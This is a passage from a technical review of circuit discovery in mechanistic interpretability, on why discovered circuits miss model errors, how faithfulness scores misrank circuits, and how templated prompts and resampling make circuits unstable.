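| ACDC, 402 edges | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Since there are only two possible answers, a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right name, so on these prompts the circuits do the task better than the model they are meant to explain. Even the EAP-IG circuit, which keeps a fifth of the model's edges, reproduces fewer than half of the errors, which is worse than random guessing would do.

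All three automated methods minimised KL divergence from the model's own output, which penalises a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes, so the searches did not cause the gap by rewarding right answers. Using resampled values raised the hand-found circuit's agreement on errors to 40.6% but lowered its agreement on right answers to 91.2%.

The pattern is less uniform on other tasks. The small docstring model chooses among fourteen argument names and is wrong on 35% of prompts. When everything outside the circuit was set to average values, the hand-found docstring circuit matched 77.1% of the model's right answers and 35.8% of its wrong ones. A 500-edge circuit from EAP-IG matched 65.6% of the right answers and 69.4% of the wrong ones.

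The rarity of errors can't fully explain the gap, because the gap also appeared where errors were common. Gemma 2 2B wrongly answered 38% of the multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge that were used to find one circuit. With 1% of the model's edges, that circuit reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers on new questions but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

### Close calls and simple corrections

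Errors may simply occur on prompts where the model only slightly prefers one answer, so a small mismatch between circuit and model can flip the result. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correctly answered prompt on which the model favored its preferred answer by the same margin, to within 0.1 logits.

This accounted for several of the gaps. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all the model's right answers, but only 46.7% of the right answers matched to errors by how close the call was. It reproduced a slightly higher share of the errors, 54.9%. For Gemma 2 2B on an easier set of science questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching at three circuit sizes.

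Close calls explain little of the gap on IOI. On the matched prompts, the hand-found circuit with average values agreed with the model on 94.9% of the prompts the model got right and 14.8% of those it got wrong. The circuit nearly always moves close calls towards the recipient's name, whereas random error alone should flip them in both directions about equally often.

Zhang and colleagues then gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search. This raised agreement on IOI errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Searching with 500 errors and 500 right answers gave 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on right answers.

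Replacement values chosen specifically for errors also helped the circuit reproduce the model's errors. But adding a constant to the logit of the giver's name reproduced at least as many errors and lost about as many right answers. Such a constant doesn't explain how the model goes wrong, so a circuit's agreement on errors can improve without the circuit becoming a better explanation.

### Where the missing errors come from

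One could defend the circuit by arguing that an account of how GPT-2 small identifies the recipient need not cover what makes the model fail. This defence would be strongest if the errors arose in parts of the model unrelated to the circuit.

Zhang and colleagues added heads to the original 26 until the circuit reproduced more errors. The original circuit uses each head at one token position, which left 3,574 other combinations of head and position to consider. They used gradients to shortlist additions, then tested those exactly. They rewarded additions that reproduced more errors, and penalised size and any loss of more than half a point in agreement on right answers.

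The search selected 63 additions to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the additions raised the circuit's agreement with the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. Its agreement with the model's right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer right answers.

Two comparisons suggest that the choice of heads mattered. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of errors. Adding a constant to the giver's logit, chosen to make the same number of right answers wrong, reproduced only 20.4%. A constant shift therefore can't match this fix, though it could match some of the earlier ones.

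The improvement also held when the ablation used resampled values. Agreement on errors rose from 40.9% to 60.9%, and agreement on right answers from 91.4% to 97.7%. However, the additions more than triple the number of head positions in the circuit. On a further sample of 5,200 prompts, they lowered agreement on right answers by 0.85 points, more than the search was meant to allow.

Zhang and colleagues traced the 137 recovered errors to two influences. In the larger one, some added heads send the S-inhibition heads information about the object being given. The S-inhibition heads normally steer the name movers away from the giver. When they passed only the resulting change in the S-inhibition signal to the original circuit's name movers, the circuit made the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts.

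They also replaced the information the added heads took from the object with information from the word "snack", leaving the rest of the prompt alone. This restored the right name on 107 prompts. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the swap, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

The other influence comes from five first-layer heads that alter how the model represents the recipient's name. The name movers then attend to that name less, and the negative name movers attend to it more. This change alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

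Most of the recovered errors pass through heads already in the circuit. This weakens the argument that the errors are separate from the circuit, since the same heads produce both right and wrong answers depending on their input.

The object's influence fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 small often fails when someone gives away "the keys". Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who also counted words such as "the" as failures, looked inside the model for signs of failure and found a learned feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", that was active on 42 of 61 failed prompts and only 3 of 239 successful ones. When they removed it, accuracy on the sentences about keys fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature predicts failure but does not seem to cause it. The experiment with "snack" gives stronger evidence of a cause because the intervention changed the answer.

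### When the score prefers the worse circuit

If a score can hide errors, it may also mislead a researcher who uses it to choose between circuits. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size. Let F be a circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts, and let Q be how often it gives the model's own answer, right or wrong, on another set. (For greater-than, Q instead counts any valid later year.) If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the other, the score misranks the pair when

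Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Their main measure of F is negative KL divergence, so higher is better. It can disagree with Q even on a single prompt. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 52% and "John" 48%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.002 but ranks "John" first. A circuit that gives them 90% and 10% ranks "Mary" first, as the model does, but has a much worse KL divergence of 0.47.

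To rule out the search method as a cause, Geng and colleagues first made circuits by editing published ones. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of a circuit with the same number of random components from outside it. The table shows the share of pairs of edited circuits that KL divergence misranked. In the Acronym task, the model predicts the letters of an acronym.

| Task | Resampled values | Average values | Zeros |
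|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zeros, the score was useless for greater-than, since choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs. The circuits it wrongly preferred in that case were on average 25.5 percentage points worse by Q.

They then compared circuits that search methods had actually found. They ran each method 30 times per task, with different prompts, and cut every circuit to the size of the published one. Edge-SP is another method that learns which edges to keep. These results combine the same four tasks:

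| Method | Misranked, resampled values | Average loss in Q | Misranked, average values | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

(The losses are those for resampled values, averaged over the misranked pairs.)

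With resampled values, most of these mistakes were small. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points. Geng and colleagues measured Q on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values each, so where a prompt has one answer, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by five points or more. In many of the others, the two circuits may be about equally good, so their order could change with another sample of prompts.

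### Changing the metric

Logit difference and probability difference misranked circuits about as often as KL divergence did. With resampled values, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs of discovered circuits for the four tasks, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. Across all three kinds of replacement, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.5% of comparisons, so checking one metric against another does not remove the risk of misranking.

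The similar averages hide large differences on particular tasks. For the edited IOI circuits, the misranking rates were:

| Replacement | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled values | 6.1% | 2.9% | 9.8% |
| Average values | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Zeros | 19.5% | 78.7% | 74.4% |

Logit difference was the most reliable of the three metrics with resampled values and the least reliable with zeros, so the best metric depends on the ablation. With zeros, a researcher would have done better to choose the circuit with the lower score.

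### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute much of the misranking to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals from outside a circuit changes the inputs to the circuit's own components, and so changes what they compute. One circuit may then score higher than another because the replacements disrupt it less, not because it is closer to what the model does.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits in which Q differed by at least half a point and KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but gave some of the excluded edges the signals they carry in the intact model on the same prompt. They then checked whether KL divergence ranked the circuit with the higher original Q above the other.

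The search grouped the excluded edges by the component that receives them. It tried ten random selections of 80% of the groups, then ten each of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, usually drawn from a larger selection that had worked. A reversal counted only if the same selection also worked on the second set of prompts.

Restoring groups of excluded edges reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampled values. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically 17 excluded edges into a single component. The ranking of two circuits can therefore depend on a few signals from outside both.

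It is less clear that distortion caused the original mistakes. Every case started out misranked and had up to 50 chances to change, so many would come out right even if restoring signals only reshuffled the rankings. The experiment had no matched random controls. The natural comparison would be to restore signals for correctly ranked pairs and count how many become misranked. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may supply information the circuit could not have computed itself.

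### A yardstick that also relies on ablation

The larger difficulty is Q, which is used to determine which circuit is better. Geng and colleagues measure Q with resample ablation, so it favours circuits that work well with resampled values. When F uses averages or zeros, a misranking may only mean that the two kinds of ablation give different results. Measuring Q with averages might have reversed some of the conclusions.

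The docstring task shows how much this can matter. By Q, the published circuit matches the model's answer on only 34% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the hand-found heads for this task and found 47.2% agreement with the model's right answers when they used resampled values, but 77.1% when they used averages.

This objection does not apply to the rates of 13.2–24.4%, because F and Q both use resampled values, but context distortion then affects both scores. The two scores still differ in what they measure, as in the example with "Mary" at 52%, and in which prompts they use. Some of these misrankings may therefore reflect chance, or the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers, instead of distortion. The restoration experiment can't settle this because the researchers did not measure Q again after restoring the signals.

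Some evidence suggests that Q tracks the quality of a circuit. Geng and colleagues also studied ten small artificial models with known mechanisms from the InterpBench collection. The known circuits scored between 97.3% and 100% on Q, and Q generally fell as the researchers replaced more of the circuits' edges. This shows that Q detects serious damage, but not that a difference of two answers in 300 is meaningful.

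In these models, a known mechanism can also be compared with a randomly edited version of it, a test that depends less on Q. KL divergence favored the circuit with the lower Q in 2.8% of such pairs with resampled values, 4.7% with averages and 30.5% with zeros. In one model, KL divergence with zeros favored the wrong circuit in 129 of 180 pairs, and the favored circuits were on average 61 points worse.

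Knowing a model's mechanism doesn't fully determine which ablation to trust, because the edges required for the mechanism can depend on the ablation, as in the compiled model that Miller and colleagues studied.

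## What templated prompts hide

A circuit's score applies only to the prompts in the dataset, whatever ablation and metric the researcher chooses. For most published circuits, a program generated those prompts by filling in a few sentence templates.

### Why researchers use templates

Templates keep words in the same position from one prompt to the next. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second "John" is the tenth token. If a two-token name replaced "Mary", the tenth token would be the comma, and averaging a head's output at that position across prompts would mix names with punctuation.

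Templates also limit answers to one token. Rai and colleagues, for example, use only addition problems where the two numbers and their sum are each one token long.

Templates also make matched pairs easier to write. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Patching* that pairs with the same form, length and tokenization are feasible for IOI or greater-than but much harder to construct for natural text and multi-step tasks.

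Single-token answers exclude most of what a language model writes, and a circuit for one-token sums may not show how the model produces longer ones. Matched prompt pairs also hide whatever the two prompts have in common. Mean and resample ablation leave the common part in place, and edge attribution patching scores any edge with the same activation on both prompts as zero, however much the model depends on it.

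Averaging over prompts can also merge different routes to the answer. Suppose the model uses edge A on one template, edge B on another, and edge C on both. The table gives each edge's average score for different mixtures of the two templates:

| Share of prompts from the first template | Edge A | Edge B | Edge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0% | 0 | 8 | 5 |

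If the two templates are mixed evenly, a researcher would probably keep all three edges. The resulting circuit would work on both templates, but it would not show that the model never uses A and B together. If one template makes up 90% of the prompts, the researcher would probably drop B, although it is the most important edge on the other 10%. An edge that scores 6 on one template and −6 on the other would average zero in an even mixture.

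Finally, a model can get the right answer by relying on a regular feature of the template instead of the rule under study. The greater-than template always gives the start year first, so Hanna and colleagues needed other wording to discover that GPT-2 small predicts a later year even when the prompt gives the end year and leaves the start year to be filled in.

### Name order and wording

Franco and colleagues tested how much an IOI circuit depends on the template by writing prompts in both name orders and fifteen wordings. They traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, using ACC++, their method for following the signals that determine where each head attends. They then computed the distance between each pair of circuits (1 minus their Jaccard overlap) and grouped similar circuits. This measure counts an edge as shared only if it carries information in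 the same direction of the residual stream in both circuits, so circuits made of the same heads can still be far apart.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into one group for ABBA prompts, where the recipient's name comes first, and another for BABA prompts, where it comes second. Wording produced no clear subgroups. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits instead formed many small groups according to the prompts' wording.

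Franco and colleagues then compared a representative circuit from each GPT-2 group. Many heads received similar signals in both circuits, but the signals that name mover 9.9 received at the last word pointed in partly opposite directions for the two name orders.

One of their BABA prompts is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic system labels "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes the same signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the signals match. On ABBA prompts the recipient is the first item, so this signal can't identify the right name. Head 9.9 instead relies on signals with vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

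A researcher who used only BABA prompts might therefore conclude that GPT-2 small picks the second name. That rule would fail on every ABBA prompt. But the model does well on both orders, so something earlier in the model must distinguish them. The difference between the two circuits may also help explain why Miller and colleagues found higher faithfulness on BABA prompts.

The labels are weaker evidence than the grouping, which does not depend on them. A language model wrote each label after seeing text on which the signal was strong, and a language model also judged how well the label fitted. The label matched strong-signal text significantly more often than random text for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive but not conclusive.

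In a further experiment, Franco and colleagues translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by sentence structure, in this case the order of the names, and only then by language. When the template was the same, circuits differed more between languages with less similar syntax (correlation 0.83), although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

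*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a sharper division between templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues used CEAP, their edge-scoring method, to find a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences from several templates. They chose a circuit size at which average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2. The templates formed two groups that shared almost no circuit edges with each other, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially.

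Circuits found on single prompts can be noisy, but noise would not explain why they agree within each group. Wu and colleagues also found different circuits for different templates in IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small.

They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be expressed in an unlimited number of templates. This would matter to anyone who hopes to control a model by altering a circuit. In one example, they found a circuit on one sentence and used it to patch another. The patch should have encouraged plural verbs, but it made the model more inclined to use singular ones.

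Wu and colleagues also argue that the models use redundant algorithms, since a person could handle all the prompts for such a task in one way. The overlap figures alone don't show this, because two different sets of edges could carry out the same algorithm.

### Variants of one task

A template can change by more than its wording or name order. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) is an early study of such changes. *Beyond Patching* cites it as evidence that circuits found on a fixed template do not always generalize across paraphrases.

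Rai and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale in 2026, using 32 variants of four tasks. Some variants changed the complexity of the prompt, for example by adding a third person to an IOI sentence. Others changed the syntax, such as from active to passive voice, or the subject matter, such as by replacing names with single letters. In one of the tasks, entity binding, the model reads what is in each box (for instance, a key in one and a rose in another) and must then name the object in a particular box.

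For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges. They then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task and compared its faithfulness with that of the circuit found on the other variant. They counted a failure to transfer only if the shortfall was larger than random variation in the test prompts would explain. Across GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this gave 136 pairs of variants:

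| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Results for the other tasks differ widely. Circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, so the surface form of a prompt can change without changing the circuit. But only three of the 21 IOI pairs transferred in both directions.

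In the 86 one-way results, the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, or the two may be distinct but overlap. Addition in Llama 3.1 8B provides an example consistent with the first possibility. When Rai and colleagues automatically split a mixture of sums, the circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not work for sums of three.

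In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for entity binding depended on which item the prompt asked about. A circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring items had a Jaccard overlap of 0.60–0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth. A dataset that always asked about the first item would therefore give a circuit that works well on only a small part of the task.

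However, overlap is a poor guide to transfer in general. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that transferred neither way. Two circuits can therefore share about half of their combined edges and still fail on each other's prompts.

### One circuit for two tasks

If a dataset does contain prompts that the model handles differently, one might expect the circuit to score badly and so reveal the problem. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing tasks that have little in common. For Llama 3.1 8B, they found one circuit on addition, one on entity binding and one on an equal mixture, each with 5% of the model's edges. The faithfulness scores were:

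| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits were nearly useless on each other's task. The third did as well on addition as the specialised circuit and better on entity binding. Other pairs of tasks, GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and two other search methods gave similar results. **A circuit can therefore be faithful to a whole dataset even if the model handles different parts of it in different ways.**

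Rai and colleagues checked whether the mixed circuit was a new mechanism common to both tasks by looking up its edges in the two specialised circuits. They found 28% of the edges in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit therefore mostly combines parts of the other two.

The mixed circuit shares only 43% of its edges with the addition circuit, which is the same size, yet it scores just as well on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges must therefore have been unnecessary for that score, or replaceable by others. Since 5% of this model's edges is tens of thousands, there seems to be plenty of room for two mechanisms. A much smaller circuit might not have been able to do both tasks.

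The experiment used clearly different tasks, but the same thing could happen with two name orders or two groups of agreement templates. A good average score on such a dataset does not show that the model processes all the prompts in the same way.

### New samples and new wording

To compare circuits for two different templates properly, we need to know how much a circuit changes when the template stays the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this kind of variation.

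One study patched single edges in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its average effect. With edge attribution patching, which estimates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. If researchers rank edges by their average scores over a small dataset, the ranking may therefore change with a different sample of prompts.

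Méloux and colleagues then searched for whole circuits, using IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They changed the data in three separate ways. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, generated new prompts, and paraphrased the existing ones, except for the agreement prompts, which were too simple. The table shows averages over models and tasks. The error rate is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives a different answer from the model.

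| Change to the data | Jaccard overlap between circuits | Circuit's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generate new prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

On average, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of this study as showing that paraphrases can produce dramatically different circuits, but these averages give little evidence that they generally do.

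The gap between the first two rows is puzzling because, in theory, resampling a dataset should change an average about as much as drawing a new dataset of the same size. The size of the datasets or the way the researchers generated them may explain it.

Some of the instability may also come from circuits that were too small to be useful. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues list IOI circuits from seven combinations of settings. These circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model's answer on 69–82% of prompts. With so few edges, small differences between circuits greatly reduce their overlap. For example, two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of 5/9, or 0.56.

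Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the overlap between circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, well above their own average of 0.561.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, from May 2026, compares resampling and rewording in larger models that rate text from 1 to 5. In a light paraphrase, the researchers reworded only the instruction. For example, "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" became "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." In a heavier one, they also renamed the labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:". For comparison, they split the original data in half and found a circuit on each half. The table gives the overlap between circuits of 100 edges:

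| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Reworded instruction and new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentence similarity | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logical entailment | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, grammar | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, sentence similarity | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
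| Gemma 3 12B, logical entailment | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |

The researchers conclude that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data does. The averages support this, with 62% overlap between circuits after rewording and 65% between circuits from two halves of the data, but rewording gave the lower overlap in four of the six cases. The comparison also somewhat understates the relative effect of rewording, because each half had fewer than 100 prompt pairs, and small samples make circuits less alike.

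New labels reduced the average overlap to 42%. Each label is only a word or two, but a circuit that reads information at particular tokens may depend heavily on it. The components changed less than the edges did, and the circuits still shared 51–66% of their components with new labels.

These results are compatible with the finding that GPT-2 small uses almost separate circuits for different agreement templates. Rewording an instruction leaves the text to be rated, its label and the position of the answer unchanged, while the agreement templates may differ in ways that affect the model's computation more. Together, the studies suggest that the amount of rewording poorly predicts how much a circuit will change, so researchers have to test the particular changes that a claim should cover.

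### Grouping prompts before the search

The most direct remedy for merged routes is to separate the prompts before averaging. Rai and colleagues propose a method that does this automatically:

1. Score every edge on every prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress each prompt's list of edges to 20 numbers, and group prompts whose numbers are similar.
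4. Find one circuit for each group with any existing search method.

In three mixtures of unrelated tasks, every group the method formed contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, for example, it divided a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences into four IOI groups and three sequence groups. The resulting circuits scored well on their own task and near zero on almost all prompts from the other. When the researchers instead divided the prompts at random, each circuit worked about equally well on both tasks.

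The method was less reliable within a task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction, it put 100% of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But the circuits from these groups clearly specialised in different variants for only four of the seven pairs, and more weakly for a fifth. Random groups showed such specialisation for two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

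For the within-task tests, Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups to the number of variants, because the automatic rule for choosing it split the data too finely. A researcher with an ordinary dataset would not know that number, and would also have to work out what each group has in common and which circuit applies to a new prompt. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about the model, to be tested by seeing which prompts each circuit explains.

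### One prompt at a time

Tracing a circuit for each prompt avoids averaging. Because ACC++ also needs no corrupted prompt, it can detect signals shared by every prompt in a dataset, and it works on sentences without a template. Franco and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the circuit, MLP 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas" through a geographical association. The head then moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt, where later components reinforce it.

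However, a circuit found on one prompt does not show which other prompts use it. Franco and colleagues could interpret the two IOI groups because they had many prompts and knew the name order and wording of each. Single-prompt results also have the variation that averaging is meant to reduce. Méloux and colleagues measured large differences between prompts even when they patched each edge exactly, and Wu and colleagues warn that a circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence.

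ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so the Dallas circuit does not explain why MLP 17 writes a geography-related signal. The user also has to set a threshold for attention, and Franco and colleagues give only a rule of thumb for choosing it.

### Training for one circuit

Another idea is to build models that use the same circuit for every template. Earlier researchers had trained small code transformers with mostly zero weights, and found that their circuits were smaller than those of ordinary models. Wu and colleagues asked whether the circuits were smaller because the models had merged their routes for different templates. They tested these models on two coding tasks, one of which was choosing between single and double quotation marks.

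The models still used different circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates rose as the number of non-zero weights fell, but overlap between the two tasks rose by a comparable amount. The sparser models may have reused the same parts across templates and tasks because they had fewer parts available.

### Averaging over paraphrases

In November 2026, *Beyond Patching* took nearly the opposite approach to grouping. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, is meant to keep only what different wordings of a prompt have in common. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts per task. For each paraphrase, they computed the gradient of the task score with respect to the model's weights, which shows how small changes to each weight would affect the score. They then averaged each prompt's five gradients.

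The next step treats the attention heads in a layer as one block and its MLP as another. For each block, singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total size (measured by their squares) across the 100 prompts. Each head, or each of an MLP's two weight matrices, then gets the score

importance = consistency of the block × share of the unit

The first factor is high if the block's gradients point in similar directions on different prompts. The second is high if the unit accounts for a large part of the block's main directions, relative to its number of weights.

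The method needs no corrupted prompts to rank the units, although the task score still compares right answers with wrong ones. To test the rankings, the researchers patched heads in order of importance and measured how quickly the model lost the behaviour. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the method did about as well as or better than edge attribution patching and its variants. For IOI, its ten highest-ranked heads all belong to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, as do EAP-IG's top ten.

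These tests show that the method finds important heads, but they don't show that it finds the same heads when the wording changes. A comparison of the gradients before averaging is more relevant to that question. For each task, the researchers divided the typical distance between gradients for paraphrases of one prompt by the typical distance between gradients for different prompts. The ratio was 0.13 for one version of subject–verb agreement, 0.57 for IOI and 0.81 for a task about the colours of objects. On the colour task, rewording a prompt changed the gradient almost as much as replacing it with another prompt.

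The researchers treat such differences as noise that averaging should remove. That is reasonable if the model uses one mechanism and the wording only disturbs it. But if GPT-2 small uses almost separate sets of edges for two groups of agreement templates, averaging over paraphrases from both groups would combine the two sets into a single ranking, just as an ordinary search over mixed templates does.

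## Whether a task has one circuit

Searches for a task's circuit often return different edges when the prompts, the random seed or the order of testing changes, although phrases like "the IOI circuit" imply that a model has exactly one circuit for a task. There are at least three possible reasons for these differences, and comparing the lists of edges isn't enough to tell which apply.

The search may be noisy, so that the circuits share the important edges and differ only in ones that hardly matter. Several sets of edges may do the same job, and each search may keep a different one. Or the model may really compute the answer differently on the two sets of prompts. In the simplest cases, two further tests distinguish these explanations:

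| Explanation | Keep only the edges that all the circuits share | Test each circuit on the other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy search | nearly full performance | works |
| Interchangeable circuits | poor performance | works |
| Different computations | poor performance | fails |

A researcher also needs to repeat the search on new samples of the same kind of prompt, to see how much circuits differ when nothing important has changed.

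### Every explanation of a tiny network

The clearest evidence that a network's behavior can have more than one explanation comes from networks small enough to check exhaustively. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained such networks on logical functions like XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In one XOR network, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the function without error. Each circuit had on average about 536 valid interpretations, which are ways to assign logical operations to its neurons.

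Even the function has several correct descriptions. For example, "(a or b) and not (a and b)" gives the same answers as "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network whose states matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 perfect matches, even after excluding those that were larger than necessary.

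The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network was trained on more tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it rules out few candidate explanations. A language task has far more inputs, but a language model also has far more edges, so the toy results don't show whether language tasks also have many explanations.

### 75 circuits for one copying task

In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this question in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word.

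In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the models' training text. A fifth condition drew on all four bands and used common words more often. The researchers matched the bands for word length so that they differed mainly in frequency. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the repeated five words with random words from the same band. They ran ACDC on three samples of prompts for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

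The table shows the average overlap between circuits, and their accuracy when only the selected edges carry clean signals:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
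| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

(The smallest model is bad at the task even when intact, with an accuracy of 30–67%.)

Word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects, since the difference between the two overlap columns is statistically reliable in every model. But most of the variation also appears when the search is repeated on the same frequency band. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same band typically share less than 40% of their combined edges, yet circuits work almost as well on other bands as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

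The averages obscure a large difference in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rarer words. The researchers attribute this to size, because the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. When they repeated the study with subject–verb agreement, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Size is therefore a plausible explanation, but in Pythia-1.4B a circuit found on common words still lacks something necessary for many rare ones.

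### A core that most bands share

Edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M, but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Edges selected in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of that accuracy in every model larger than Pythia-70M.

The strict core, which keeps only the edges that every search selects, was not enough, so the circuits differ in some useful edges. ACDC may be choosing among edges that can replace one another, or many edges may each help a little and each search may drop different ones. In either case, keeping the edges that most searches select gives a better circuit than the strict core.

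Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested what one band's edges add to the strict core. They define transfer efficiency as

average gain in accuracy on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band

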